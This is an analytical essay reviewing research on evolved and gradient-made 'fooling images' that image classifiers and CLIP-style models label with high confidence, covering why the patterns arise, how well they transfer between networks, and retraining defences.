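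In the extended direct search on ViT-B/16, the mean confidence over all classes was 99.13%. For the mean to be that high, the 130 dog and cat classes must have averaged at least 93%, even if the other 870 classes all reached 100%. ViT-B/16 has the same list of breeds as AlexNet, so having many similar classes does not by itself prevent a network from making confident mistakes about them, though it may slow the search down. The CPPN images had a mean of 87.23% on ViT-B/16, which is too low for the same calculation to give a useful limit, so confidence could still be low for their dog and cat classes.

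### Models that match images with text

All the confidences so far come from classifiers with a fixed list of classes and a softmax output. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead scores how well an image matches a caption. One network turns the image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and another does the same for the caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In practice, even a photograph with a fitting caption scores only about 0.3.

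In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues looked for single images that each match many captions. To match all the captions well, they maximised the similarity to whichever one currently fitted worst. In one experiment the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The actual *Mona Lisa* scored 0.32 for its own title, and the other nine works scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for theirs. One unrecognisable image made by gradient descent scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten.

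Freiberger and colleagues then targeted 25 ImageNet classes with one image. It scored higher on those classes' labels than 99.92% of their validation photographs did on their own labels. An evolutionary search that didn't use CLIP's weights reached 97.92%. The search evolved inputs to an image decoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so the result is not a CPPN image and need not be regular. They also used gradient-based images to fool BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same general kind as CLIP.

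Unrecognisable images can also score higher than real photographs in CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption by cosine similarity, without softmax. Softmax can exaggerate confidence by turning modest differences between scores into near certainty, but the CLIP result suggests that it isn't the only reason these images score so highly. Cosine similarities don't have to add up to 100% as softmax confidences do, so one image can score higher than the real photographs for every caption.

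Freiberger and colleagues suspect a cause specific to these models. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in somewhat separate regions, which is why real image-caption pairs only reach a similarity of about 0.3, and why an unnatural image can fit the captions better than any photograph does. When the researchers shifted the two regions closer together, the gradient-descent image for 25 classes beat only 3.2% of the photographs. A new image made against the shifted model beat 63.2%, so the gap between the regions seems to be an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

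In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas, made random changes to single colour values, and kept those that brought the image closer to a chosen target. An open version of CLIP ranked the target caption first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases, with 0.29% of the image's values changed. For DINOv3, which learns from images without any text, the success rate was 85.8%. In a test on 64 targets, cropping the CLIP images to 90% of their size reduced the success rate from about 94% to under 5%. The CPPN images of 2015 were tested more strictly in this respect, because their confidence scores were averages over ten different crops.

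No published experiment appears to have tested how confidently the multimodal chat models of 2025 and 2026 name an object when shown evolved CPPN images. The evidence on these images covers classifiers trained on MNIST and ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 is the most recent of these with a full set of results. The same measurement would be hard to extend to a chat model, because it can answer that a picture is an abstract pattern and has no fixed list of classes to spread its confidence over.

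In the Picbreeder replication by Earle and colleagues, multimodal models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose which CPPN images to breed, with instructions to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. When the experiment gave the model many different personalities, 10–20% of the published images were fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that people couldn't interpret. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks and cite the 2015 fooling images. Some of the personalities may instead have led the model to choose these patterns, since one was drawn to bad analogue television reception and another loved fractals. But two smaller open models, both versions of Qwen3-VL, ended up producing almost nothing except high-frequency noise, which suggests that at least some multimodal models favour such patterns even when told to look for objects.

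## Which patterns appear, and does the classifier or the encoding put them there?

The encoding makes stripes, mirror symmetry and repeated motifs likely for every class, and the classifier determines which of them survive for a particular class. The evidence for the classifier's role is fairly good on handwritten digits and weaker on ImageNet. It is harder to tell whether the classifier also favours large numbers of copies, such as a picture full of buttons. The only direct experiment on this was small, and softmax makes its result difficult to interpret.

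### What the images contain

On ImageNet, the features a person can pick out are mostly colours and small parts. Nguyen and colleagues point to the orange and blue of the "starfish", the red stitching on white of the "baseball" and the grid of buttons in the "remote control". The orange belongs to the starfish, but the blue is the water around it. An ImageNet label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't mark where the animal ends, so a classifier can learn to use blue water as well as the animal's arms as evidence for "starfish".

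In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (2016), Lehman, Risi and Clune evolved coloured 3D objects with CPPNs, using a classifier's confidence in renderings from six angles as fitness. Letting the background colour evolve along with the object raised the confidence significantly over ten runs, while letting the lighting evolve did not. They give the example of a fish, which a network may recognise only against blue. The result suggests that these searches exploit backgrounds as well as objects, though it doesn't show which colours helped which classes.

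The MNIST patterns are simpler. Images LeNet labels "1" tend to have vertical bars, and images it labels "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, roughly where a handwritten 2 has its base. Images for "3" and "8" often look alike. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 3 and its mirror image together make an 8, so LeNet may have learned some features that the two digits share.

These patterns recurred across 50 independent runs, which produced 500 images at 99.99% confidence. This is the 2015 paper's best evidence that the classifier affects which patterns appear. CPPNs produce bars easily, so the encoding can explain why there are bars at all, but not why they are mostly vertical for one digit and low and horizontal for another. The same encoding produced the images for all ten digits, and the runs had no common ancestors. A search for a "1" differed from a search for a "2" only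 in which of LeNet's outputs counted as fitness.

Nguyen and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, and they don't report how many of the 50 images for "2" have the low bar. The 3s and 8s also show that a visible pattern may not fully explain the label LeNet gives. At 99.99% confidence, the score for the labelled digit must be at least 9.2 higher than the score for any other. If one picture gets 99.99% for "3" and a similar-looking one gets 99.99% for "8", the gap between the "3" and "8" scores changes by at least 18.4 from one picture to the other. The pattern they share can't account for that change, so LeNet must be responding to some difference between them, possibly one that a person would overlook.

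### Runs that agree and runs that differ

The images evolved for ImageNet classes vary a great deal from class to class. In a sample that Nguyen and colleagues picked to show this variety, the classifier's mean confidence was 99.12%. They take the variety as a sign that the images aren't random. They had some reason to expect much less of it, because work on adversarial perturbations had already shown that an invisible change to an image can flip its label. Evolution could therefore have produced nearly the same picture for all 1,000 classes, with a small adjustment for each.

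Variety alone is weak evidence, though, because random mutation also makes images drift apart, especially in a search with 1,000 separate champions. Checking whether separate runs produce the same pattern for the same class, as they tended to on MNIST, is more informative.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the published examples differ between runs. Within one run, the top images for three kinds of lizard look alike, and so do the top images for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. In another run, the three lizard images again resemble one another, but their design differs from that in the first run. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each class has several discriminative features and that evolution finds different ones in different runs, so there are many ways to fool the same network for one class.

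Common descent can explain part of this resemblance, since one lizard class's champion may be a slightly altered copy of another's. According to the University of Oslo's *ICCC'24 update*, a web page about a later project that evolves sounds, 17.9% of new champions in an earlier image experiment of the same kind were offspring of another class's champion. Even one such replacement can make two classes' images look alike for a long time afterwards. But a copy can replace another class's champion only if the classifier gives related pictures high scores for both classes. So the resemblance within a run probably does reflect something about how AlexNet groups lizards, while the particular design may depend on which ancestor happened to score well first.

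If different runs find different designs for the same class, the stitched image shows one way to get the label "baseball", and other ways may involve no stitches. Nguyen and colleagues had five runs, and therefore five "baseball" champions, but they don't say how many had stitches. If all five did, that would be a good reason to think that AlexNet relies on stitching, whereas if only one did, it would show only that stitching is one of the things that can work.

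### Removing the repeated elements

Many of the images evolved for ImageNet classes repeat one motif. A CPPN with a sine node produces such repetition whether or not the classifier responds to it, so there could be many buttons and stitches only because the encoding makes a motif easy to repeat.

Nguyen and colleagues used ablation to test whether repeated motifs come only from the encoding or whether the classifier also favours them. They removed some copies of the motif from images by hand and ran the classifier again. If the repetition came only from the encoding, removing copies should not have changed the classifier's confidence. Confidence did drop in many of the images, but only slightly. They concluded that the extra copies make the network more confident that the image belongs to the class.

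The experiment is suggestive at best. It used hand-picked images and edits, with no reported count of images tested, average drop in confidence, or figure for how often confidence stayed the same. It also had no control edit. The search produced each image over thousands of rounds, discarding anything that scored lower, so the image is probably close to a local peak, where most changes reduce confidence a little. Removing a patch of background of the same size might have caused the same small drop. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from losing a button and how much came from changing a finely tuned image at all.

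The ablation also left part of the repeated pattern in place, so it tested whether, for example, ten buttons are better than six, not whether the network needs buttons at all. Removing every stitch would better test the hypothesis that AlexNet recognises baseballs by their stitching.

### Why a small drop is hard to interpret

Even with a control, the size of the drop would be a poor guide to how much a motif matters, because softmax flattens out near 100%. A toy model shows the problem. Suppose that all 999 rival classes have a score of 0, that the picture without any motifs scores 5 for the target class, and that each motif adds 2. The confidence for a target score of $z$ is then

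$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + 999}$$

| Motifs in the picture | Target score | Confidence | Drop if one motif goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 52% | 39 points |
| 2 | 9 | 89% | 37 points |
| 3 | 11 | 98.4% | 9 points |
| 4 | 13 | 99.8% | 1.4 points |

Every motif contributes the same amount to the score, but removing one lowers the classifier's confidence by 1.4 percentage points in the picture with four motifs and by 37 points in the picture with two. Removing all four motifs would lower confidence from 99.8% to 13%. So when confidence is already near 100%, a small drop after removing a motif doesn't prove that the motif contributed little.

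A small drop in confidence doesn't prove a large contribution either, because a drop is hard to interpret without knowing the starting confidence. If the picture at 52% loses a detail worth only 0.1, its confidence falls by about 2.5 points, which is more than the saturated picture loses when a whole motif is removed.

A fairly easy way around this is to convert each confidence to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before comparing. In the toy model, the log-odds fall by 2 for each missing motif, whatever the starting point. In a real network, they would also reflect any change in the rival classes' scores, which is arguably desirable because confidence depends on the gap between the class's score and its rivals'. Real motifs surely don't add equal amounts, and real rival scores aren't all 0, but the saturation comes from the softmax formula and doesn't depend on those simplifications.

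The toy model also suggests how the encoding and the classifier could together produce a picture full of buttons. MAP-Elites accepts any improvement, however small, so an image with a fourth motif that raises the confidence from 98.4% to 99.8% replaces the champion. A CPPN can often add that motif by changing one weight. If the encoding had to draw every button separately, the same gain might take too long to find. Extra buttons could still appear if they didn't affect the classifier's confidence, but nothing would select for them.

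Images made without a CPPN provide some evidence that the classifier contributes to the patterns. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used gradient ascent on the pixels to find pictures that raise a class score, and parts of objects, such as a fox's ears, appeared several times in one image. Nguyen and colleagues cite this as support for their reading, and it is probably better support than the ablation, since a grid of pixel values has no built-in tendency to repeat. Repeated parts would raise the class score in a network that roughly adds up evidence from separate places in the image.

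The scoring procedure can add regularities. Lehman and colleagues multiplied the confidences from six views of each 3D object, and the search often produced goblets, joysticks and other shapes that look nearly the same from every side. They attribute this partly to many of the real objects being round, and partly to the six views, since a round shape is the easiest way to score well in all of them. Their gallery also includes single objects that contain several copies of a banana, an ice lolly or a matchstick. They say this repetition helps to maximise confidence, but they don't test it by removing copies. For the flat images of 2015, fitness on ImageNet was averaged over ten crops, including mirror images, which may have given symmetric pictures a slight advantage.

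### The same encoding with other selectors

Another way to measure how much the selector affects the patterns is to keep the encoding and change the selector. On Picbreeder, people bred recognisable skulls and butterflies from CPPNs, while selecting for AlexNet's confidence produced abstract patterns. The contrast is large, but the two projects also differed in the inputs to their CPPNs and in whether the search had fixed targets.

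Earle and colleagues' replication of Picbreeder allows a cleaner comparison because they varied the selector within one system. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, replaced the human users. In each session, a model received a sample of 100 published pictures and either picked one to continue from or started afresh. For each of 20 generations, it received 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation. It then published one picture with a title. (Human sessions averaged 22 generations, with a median of 11.) Separate copies of the model rated published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influenced which ones later sessions received. A full run had 2,000 sessions, and they ran each setting six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

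They scored the resulting archives with embeddings, mainly from SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in the same space. The first measure matches each of 1,824 names of common objects to the picture that fits it best and averages the fit. The second is how widely the pictures spread out in the embedding space, and the third is how widely short captions that Gemini wrote for the pictures spread out. Higher is better on all three.

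| Selector | Fit to object names | Spread of images | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Random parents, but Gemini picks starting pictures and rates | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People, after 2,000 sessions | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

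The fit to object names is 0.080 when choices are random, 0.087 when Gemini chooses, and 0.089 when people do. The standard errors are about 0.001, so the selector clearly makes a difference, and Gemini's score is closer to the human score than to the random one. Part of Gemini's gain comes from its prompt, which asked for pictures that resemble familiar real-world objects, a goal Picbreeder's users did not have. In the default setting, Gemini added almost no visual variety over random selection.

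These scores probably make the archives look more alike than they are. Earle and colleagues find the human pictures sharper, more refined and more diverse, and say models tend to take smaller steps. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. A model also reached a car, but through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The scores also rely on neural networks, which can themselves be fooled. The archive with 1,000 personalities scores higher than the human one on the spread of its captions, yet 10–20% of its images are the fine-grained patterns that people can't interpret.

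The models' pictures are more informative than the averages. With default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its archives with dozens of near-copies of a few forms, especially foxes and fishbones. When it could see its last ten steps instead of one, it filled several independent runs with soda-can tops seen from above, which were almost absent at other settings. The project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, lists the top-rated pictures from one such run, and all of them are can tops, each with a perfect average of 5.00. Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly drew mushroom-like forms. A session whose personality prompt asked for the dry red of terracotta produced plain swatches of that colour.

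The encoding was the same in all of these runs, so it can't explain why one setting ended in foxes and another in soda cans. As with the bars on MNIST, the recurrence across separate runs suggests that selection by the classifier produced these forms. The encoding probably limited which forms could appear. A CPPN that receives the distance from the centre can easily draw the concentric circles that make up most of a can top, and CPPNs can also easily produce the rough mirror symmetry of a fox's face. The forms that took over seem to be ones that the classifier scored highly and the encoding could produce.

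Even a little selection has some effect. In the second row of the table, Gemini chose only the starting picture for each session and gave ratings, and all 20 generations of breeding were random. Those archives still scored slightly higher than the fully random ones on the fit to object names and the spread of captions, though not on the spread of images, and Earle and colleagues saw a few recognisable forms in them. The search for fooling images selects far more often, because every new picture competes for a place in the archive, so the classifier's responses have much more opportunity to shape the result.

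### The same classifier with other encodings

Given enough search, two different encodings produce images that AlexNet labels with high confidence, yet the CPPN patterns look nothing like the evolved static. The order people see in the fooling images therefore comes mostly from the encoding.

Class-specific details also appear in pictures made by gradient ascent without a CPPN, so they may not come from the encoding. When Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient ascent with no constraint except high confidence, the pictures were mostly unrecognisable. Adding regularisation, a set of penalties and blurring steps that steer the search away from noisy pixels, made them more recognisable. With the simplest penalty, the average confidence for 20 example classes was still 98.6%. Heavier blurring kept many classes below 99%, though some of those pictures were clearer. Simonyan and colleagues, who also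 used a penalty, got dog faces and cup handles as well as fox ears.

So the images seem to need a bias towards order before a person can see anything class-specific in them, and either a CPPN or a smoothing penalty can supply it. Neither contains any information about foxes or baseballs, so that information has to come from the classifier, the only part of the system that learned from photographs. A particular colour or shape may still be there by chance, but blurring would not produce dog faces for the dog classes.

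The encoding also mattered in an experiment with sounds. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites with YAMNet, a classifier with 521 classes of sound such as instruments and everyday noises. In some runs a CPPN produced the sound directly. In others its output went through a second evolving network of audio filters and similar components, much like the patch of a modular synthesiser. The runs with the second network reached a higher total confidence, and the researchers found the resulting sounds more pleasing in informal listening, perhaps because they resembled familiar synthesisers. YAMNet was the same in all runs, so the encoding changed both how well the search did and the kind of sounds it found.

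### Recognisable images and the art exhibition

Some of the evolved images look like their class, at least to a viewer who knows the label. Nguyen and colleagues list a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry, a ski mask, a spotlight and a monarch butterfly, and they show a few others next to training photographs. They don't estimate how many of the 1,000 classes this applies to.

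Several of these objects have structures that a CPPN draws easily. A chain-link fence is one motif repeated over the whole frame, a keyboard is a grid of keys, and a butterfly is mirror-symmetric. The evolved "remote control" has the buttons of a real one but not its outline, whereas a photograph of a fence often has no outline either. This suggests that an image becomes recognisable when the regularities of the encoding happen to match the global shape of the object, though a few selected examples can't establish it. Someone could test the idea by having people rate all 1,000 champions and comparing the ratings for repetitive objects with the rest.

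The researchers also entered a selection of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The images were among the 35.5% of submissions accepted and the 21.3% given awards, and they then hung in the university's art museum. This shows that the jury found them attractive or interesting. But an abstract picture can win a prize without a recognisable subject, so the result has little bearing on whether people could tell what AlexNet had labelled the images.

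### Innovation Engines

In the same year as the fooling paper, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented almost the same search as a success, calling it an Innovation Engine. It combines an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions with a trained network used to identify which differences are interesting. Earlier algorithms that rewarded novelty needed a hand-written formula for how different two solutions are, which works badly for images because two screens of static differ in nearly every pixel but are equally dull. A classifier provides a more meaningful measure, since a new picture counts as novel if it is classified as a church when the archive has only mosques.

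The first version used the same components as the fooling experiment: CPPN images, MAP-Elites, 1,000 ImageNet classes as niches and a classifier's confidence as fitness. Lehman and colleagues write that many of its pictures "resembled creative depictions of real-world objects", whereas the fooling paper stresses that people would not recognise them. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a person who could not name the class unprompted may still see a resemblance once told what it is. Both papers also illustrate their point with selected images.

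The 2016 3D version gives a better idea of how much resemblance there is. Its CPPN takes a position in space and returns whether there is material there and what colour it is. The classifier was a version of GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet. Two runs, each of 2.5 million evaluations, reached an average confidence above 85% in 18.2% and 15.1% of the niches. The search often got stuck on very specific classes, such as single dog breeds, and on complicated scenes, such as a grocery store.

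Lehman and colleagues then asked 23 people 20 questions. Each question named a class and showed three renderings to rank by resemblance to it. The classifier's confidence in the named class was above 95% for one rendering and about 20% for another. The third was a distractor that had high confidence for a different class. People ranked both of the first two significantly above the distractor, which was not the overall favourite in any question.

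The distractor helps separate the classifier's effect from the encoding's. It came from the same kind of CPPN and also had high confidence, so it presumably shared much of the other objects' symmetry and general style. It differed mainly in the class the search had targeted. If the encoding alone determined what the objects looked like, people would have had no reason to prefer the other two. The study is small, however, and drew its questions only from niches where evolution had succeeded. Its objects also had to look right from six angles, which may make them easier to recognise than flat fooling images. Because people were given the class name, the rankings show how closely the objects resembled the class, not whether people could have identified them without it.

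The team also had five of the objects printed in coloured sandstone, photographed them and ran the photographs through the classifier. Its first choice was still "starfish" for the starfish, and for the mushroom it was "bolete", a kind of mushroom. For the goldfinch, "lorikeet", another colourful bird, was only the fifth choice. The first choice was "conch" for the jellyfish and "hammer" for the hammerhead shark, although the correct class was among the top eight for both. The researchers had picked objects that were colourful and had interesting features, so this isn't a fair sample. Still, printing and photographing an object destroys any exact arrangement of pixel values, and the first choices for the starfish, the mushroom and the hammerhead were correct or close in shape. For at least these three objects, the classifier seems to have been responding partly to features large enough for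 a person to see.

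## Do the images fool other networks, or networks trained to reject them?

Many of the evolved images also fool networks that were not used to evolve them, though usually with much lower confidence. In 2015, retraining networks to reject the images worked fairly well on ImageNet but failed on MNIST. A lighter form of retraining, tried in 2025, mostly failed on ImageNet.

Testing the images on a second, separately trained network helps show whether the search only exploits quirks of a single network. If AlexNet labels a picture "baseball" only because of a quirk in its own weights, the second network would probably label it something else, since its quirks would be different. If the second network also labels it "baseball", the picture very likely contains something, though not necessarily the stitching, that both networks learned to treat as evidence for the class.

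### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and the same training images end up with different final weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained a pair like this on each dataset. They evolved CPPN images against each network (1,000 per network on ImageNet, 300 on MNIST) and then showed them to its twin. The two figures in each cell are for the two directions of the test:

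| | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks give the same top label | 62.8%, 65.9% | 43.3%, 48.7% |
| Both give the same label with at least 99% confidence | 5.0%, 7.2% | 27.3%, 27.3% |
| Of the images with matching labels, those that score higher on the original network | 95.1%, 98.0% | 88.5%, 95.9% |

On ImageNet, the two networks would agree on about 0.1% of the images by chance, even if the second network tends to put all strange patterns into a few classes. The search keeps one image per class, so the 1,000 images have close to 1,000 different labels, and a network that labelled every one "window screen" would match the first network about once. The networks agree on nearly two thirds of the images, which is strong evidence that they share much of what the search exploits.

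The confidence transfers much less well. Only about 6% of the ImageNet images get 99% or more from both networks. This is partly because many never reached 99% on the network they were evolved to fool, where the median in the main experiment was 88%. The rest is probably due to details that raise the score on only one network. For example, the earlier "baseball" image needs a score about 12.4 points higher for "baseball" than for each other class to get a confidence of 99.6%. If 6 of those points come from properties that both networks respond to and 6.4 from peculiarities of the first, the lead on the second network is only 6 points and the confidence is 29%. "Baseball" still ranks first by a wide margin, because each of the other 999 classes gets less than 0.1%.

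Averaged over the two directions, 96.6% of the matching ImageNet images score higher on the original network. If the search had exploited only properties the two networks share, the figure should have been near 50%. But a search that picks the best of about two million pictures by one network's output will favor any detail that raises that output, even slightly. A figure near 100% therefore shows that the search fitted the images to the original network to some extent, but shows little about how much. The average fall in log-odds from one network to the other would be a better measure, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it.

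On MNIST, the two networks had the same design and training data, but they agreed on 46.0% of the images on average, compared with 10% by chance. This is surprisingly low, given that the original confidences were mostly around 99.99%. One possible reason is that the MNIST images reach near-certain scores within a few generations, without needing the properties that handwritten digits share. On ImageNet, the search also averaged its scores over ten crops, which may have removed some of the more fragile details.

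Images evolved for 9, 6 and 2 fooled both MNIST networks most often. Among those that both networks labelled with at least 99% confidence, separate runs had produced similar designs. Because these designs recur across runs and fool both networks, they are probably the best evidence in the 2015 paper that evolution found something the networks had learned from the digits themselves. Nguyen and colleagues don't give transfer rates for each digit, so it isn't clear how much less often images for the other seven fooled both networks.

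### Networks with different designs

Two copies of AlexNet might agree because they share a design, rather than because of the photographs they were trained on. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs but the same training set. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same top label as GoogLeNet did, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label on 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet.

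These rates are about 200 times chance, but less than a third of the rate between twins. They are also lower than the agreement on ordinary photographs. AlexNet's error rate is 42.6% and GoogLeNet's is 31.3%, so even if they never misclassified the same photograph, both would classify 26.1% of photographs correctly. The true overlap is surely much larger, so a typical evolved image is more specific to one network than a photograph is.

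In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using the mean confidence of AlexNet, CaffeNet (a close variant of AlexNet) and GoogLeNet as the fitness. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with a mean confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. All three networks were fooled in each of these classes, because even with two networks at 100%, the third must be at least 70% confident for the mean to reach 90%.

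The median over all classes was 65.2%, which is harder to interpret because the published results don't list the three networks separately. If AlexNet and CaffeNet both give nearly 100% and GoogLeNet gives nearly nothing, the mean is about 67%, so an image at the median could have fooled only the two similar networks. Still, the 231 classes change how the low transfer rates should be interpreted, because they show that images that fool quite different networks exist for many classes, and that a search finds them when the fitness function rewards it. A search against one network doesn't reward this, so most of the images it produces are partly fitted to that network.

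Some images evolved against a single network still fool many others. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) took 10,000 images that Nguyen had evolved in ten runs of the 2015 algorithm and tested them on ten ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to later designs such as DenseNet-161 and MobileNet v2. They chose 20 that at least nine of the ten networks put in the same class, with a median confidence of 92.61%, leaving out images that simply looked like their class. Because they wanted pictures to show to people, they didn't report how many of the 10,000 would have qualified, so the result doesn't show how common such images are.

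Wu and Fu (2019), in *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks*, report much worse transfer for evolved images. They made "starfish" images on a network called VGG19 and tried them on four others. Evolved CPPN images succeeded 0–1% of the time, compared with 91–96% for images from CPPNs whose weights they had adjusted by gradient ascent. If this gap held up, it would mean that the search method matters more for transfer than the encoding does. But their main results concern a single class. They also write that smooth images in general, which include the evolved ones, can fool a commercial image-recognition service, while their table gives evolved images a 0% success rate on that service. The result seems to deserve little weight against the 2015 tests, which covered 1,000 classes.

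All the networks in these tests are convolutional. Gupta and colleagues evolved a separate set of images for each of their three networks and report no transfer tests, so it is unclear how often a pattern evolved against a convolutional network also fools a vision transformer.

### Evidence from inside the networks

The transfer results suggest that separately trained networks share some features and not others. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues found the same thing by comparing the internal units of such networks. Clune was also an author, so the method is different but the team is not independent. They trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to the ImageNet validation photographs, then looked for the unit in another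 network whose responses correlated best with it.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1. For others the best match was only about 0.3, so the second network had no single equivalent unit. Both kinds appeared in all five convolutional layers. A network can lack a matching unit and still represent the same feature, because one network may use six units to represent faces where another uses five. But Li and colleagues concluded that networks share a core of features and that only some networks learn the rarer ones. An evolved image should therefore transfer if it relies on the core features but not if it relies on the rarer ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and units that agree on photographs could still disagree on pictures that look nothing like photographs.

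More recent networks also have their own peculiarities. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. The network then gave the adjusted noise the same label as the photograph. They tested ten image networks, and people could hardly ever recognise the images made by matching a late stage. The images that other networks failed to recognise tended to be the same ones that people did. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that both people and other networks respond to. The network-specific part of this result seems to be of the same kind as in the 2015 transfer tests, although these images weren't made with CPPNs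 and the search used the network's internal responses.

### Retraining on MNIST and ImageNet

A classifier that was never trained on evolved patterns hasn't learned to reject them, so Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network that included them. They added a class for fooling images to the training set, filled it with CPPN images from the earlier searches, and ran a new search against the trained network. Half of the added images came from the last generation of each search and half from the first, when the CPPNs are still simple and most of their images probably don't fool a classifier. The new class was therefore closer to "images made by a CPPN" than to "images that fool a classifier".

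On MNIST they did this repeatedly, producing a series of 15 networks. The second network's training set included 6,000 CPPN images, and each later network's set added 1,000 more that had been evolved to fool the network before it. By the end, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The original network's median confidence on newly evolved images was 99.99%, and the fifteenth's was 99.15%.

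In between, the confidence dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was back at 97.55% and 99.96% for the networks that followed them. It stayed above 97% for the other retrained networks. Each network learned to reject the old images, but the search then found new ones. If each round had removed some of the ways to fool the network, the later networks should have been harder to fool than the fourth, since they also had many more examples to learn from. The two dips look more like lucky outcomes of particular training runs.

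On ImageNet, a single round of retraining had a much larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 CPPN images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. They say that retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. With the imbalance, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on the original validation photographs did not change.

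Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, since a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background, which a CPPN can imitate fairly well. A photograph has lighting, clutter and fine natural texture that CPPN images mostly lack.

To find out what the retrained network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder that it had never seen. It put 45 of them (64%) in the class for CPPN images, so it had learned something about the general style of these pictures, not just the particular patterns that had fooled its predecessor. This helps to explain why the new search struggled, because every picture it could draw came from the same kind of encoding. It also means the network rejected many pictures in which people recognise an object. Nguyen and colleagues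 don't report whether static, which has a completely different style, still fooled it.

A network can learn to recognise the style of CPPN pictures without changing how it recognises baseballs. Suppose the stitched image's baseball score is still 12.4 higher than its scores for the other 999 objects, but its score for the new class is 2 points higher than its baseball score. The confidence for "baseball" is then about 12%, close to the median that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The drop from 88.1% to 11.7% therefore doesn't show that the network stopped treating red stitches as evidence for "baseball". It may have kept all its old features and added a detector for CPPN pictures that raises the new class's score above baseball's.

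### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues also added a 1,001st class, but they changed only the last layer of each network and left the others frozen. They used 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation, and trained for ten epochs (passes through the training set), by which point the networks had recovered their normal accuracy on photographs. Then they ran the searches again, with the CPPN search at its original budget and the direct search at its extended one. The table gives median confidences:

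| Network | CPPN, before | CPPN, after | Direct, before | Direct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 84.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 60.1% | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 75.4% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Retraining changed the results for CPPN images only slightly. On ResNet-50, the search succeeded for slightly fewer classes, 82.3% instead of 87.0%, but the network's confidence for a typical class rose. Tuning the last layer may have made that network more confident in general. Comparing its confidence on ordinary photographs before and after retraining would test this, but Gupta and colleagues don't report those figures.

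AlexNet allows the closest comparison with the 2015 result. Both teams gave the CPPN search the same number of pictures and generations, and both started from a median of about 90%, but retraining lowered it to 11.7% in 2015 and only to 84.0% in Gupta and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues froze all but the last layer, which holds only about 7% of AlexNet's 60 million weights. They also trained for much less time, ten epochs against roughly 90 in 2015 (450,000 steps of 256 images each), and may have chosen a different mix of early and late images. The number of fooling images can't explain the gap, since they used slightly more.

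The last layer calculates the score for class $i$ as a weighted sum,

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of feature values that the earlier layers produce for image $x$, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and offset for the class. In 2015 training could change everything in this formula, so the network could develop new features that respond to the style of CPPN pictures. In 2025 $h$ was fixed. The new class had to recognise all CPPN pictures with one weighted sum of features that had developed for sorting photographs, and the search only needed to find a picture for which that sum was low and the sum for "baseball" was high.

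Bendale and Boult showed, using an unmodified AlexNet, that the frozen features still contain information that distinguishes fooling images from photographs. For each class, their method, OpenMax, stores the average pattern of class scores for correctly classified training photographs. If a new image's scores are too far from the average for its top class, OpenMax moves probability to an extra "unknown" class. On a mixture of 50,000 validation photographs, 15,000 photographs of unfamiliar objects and 15,000 fooling images from 2015, OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network.

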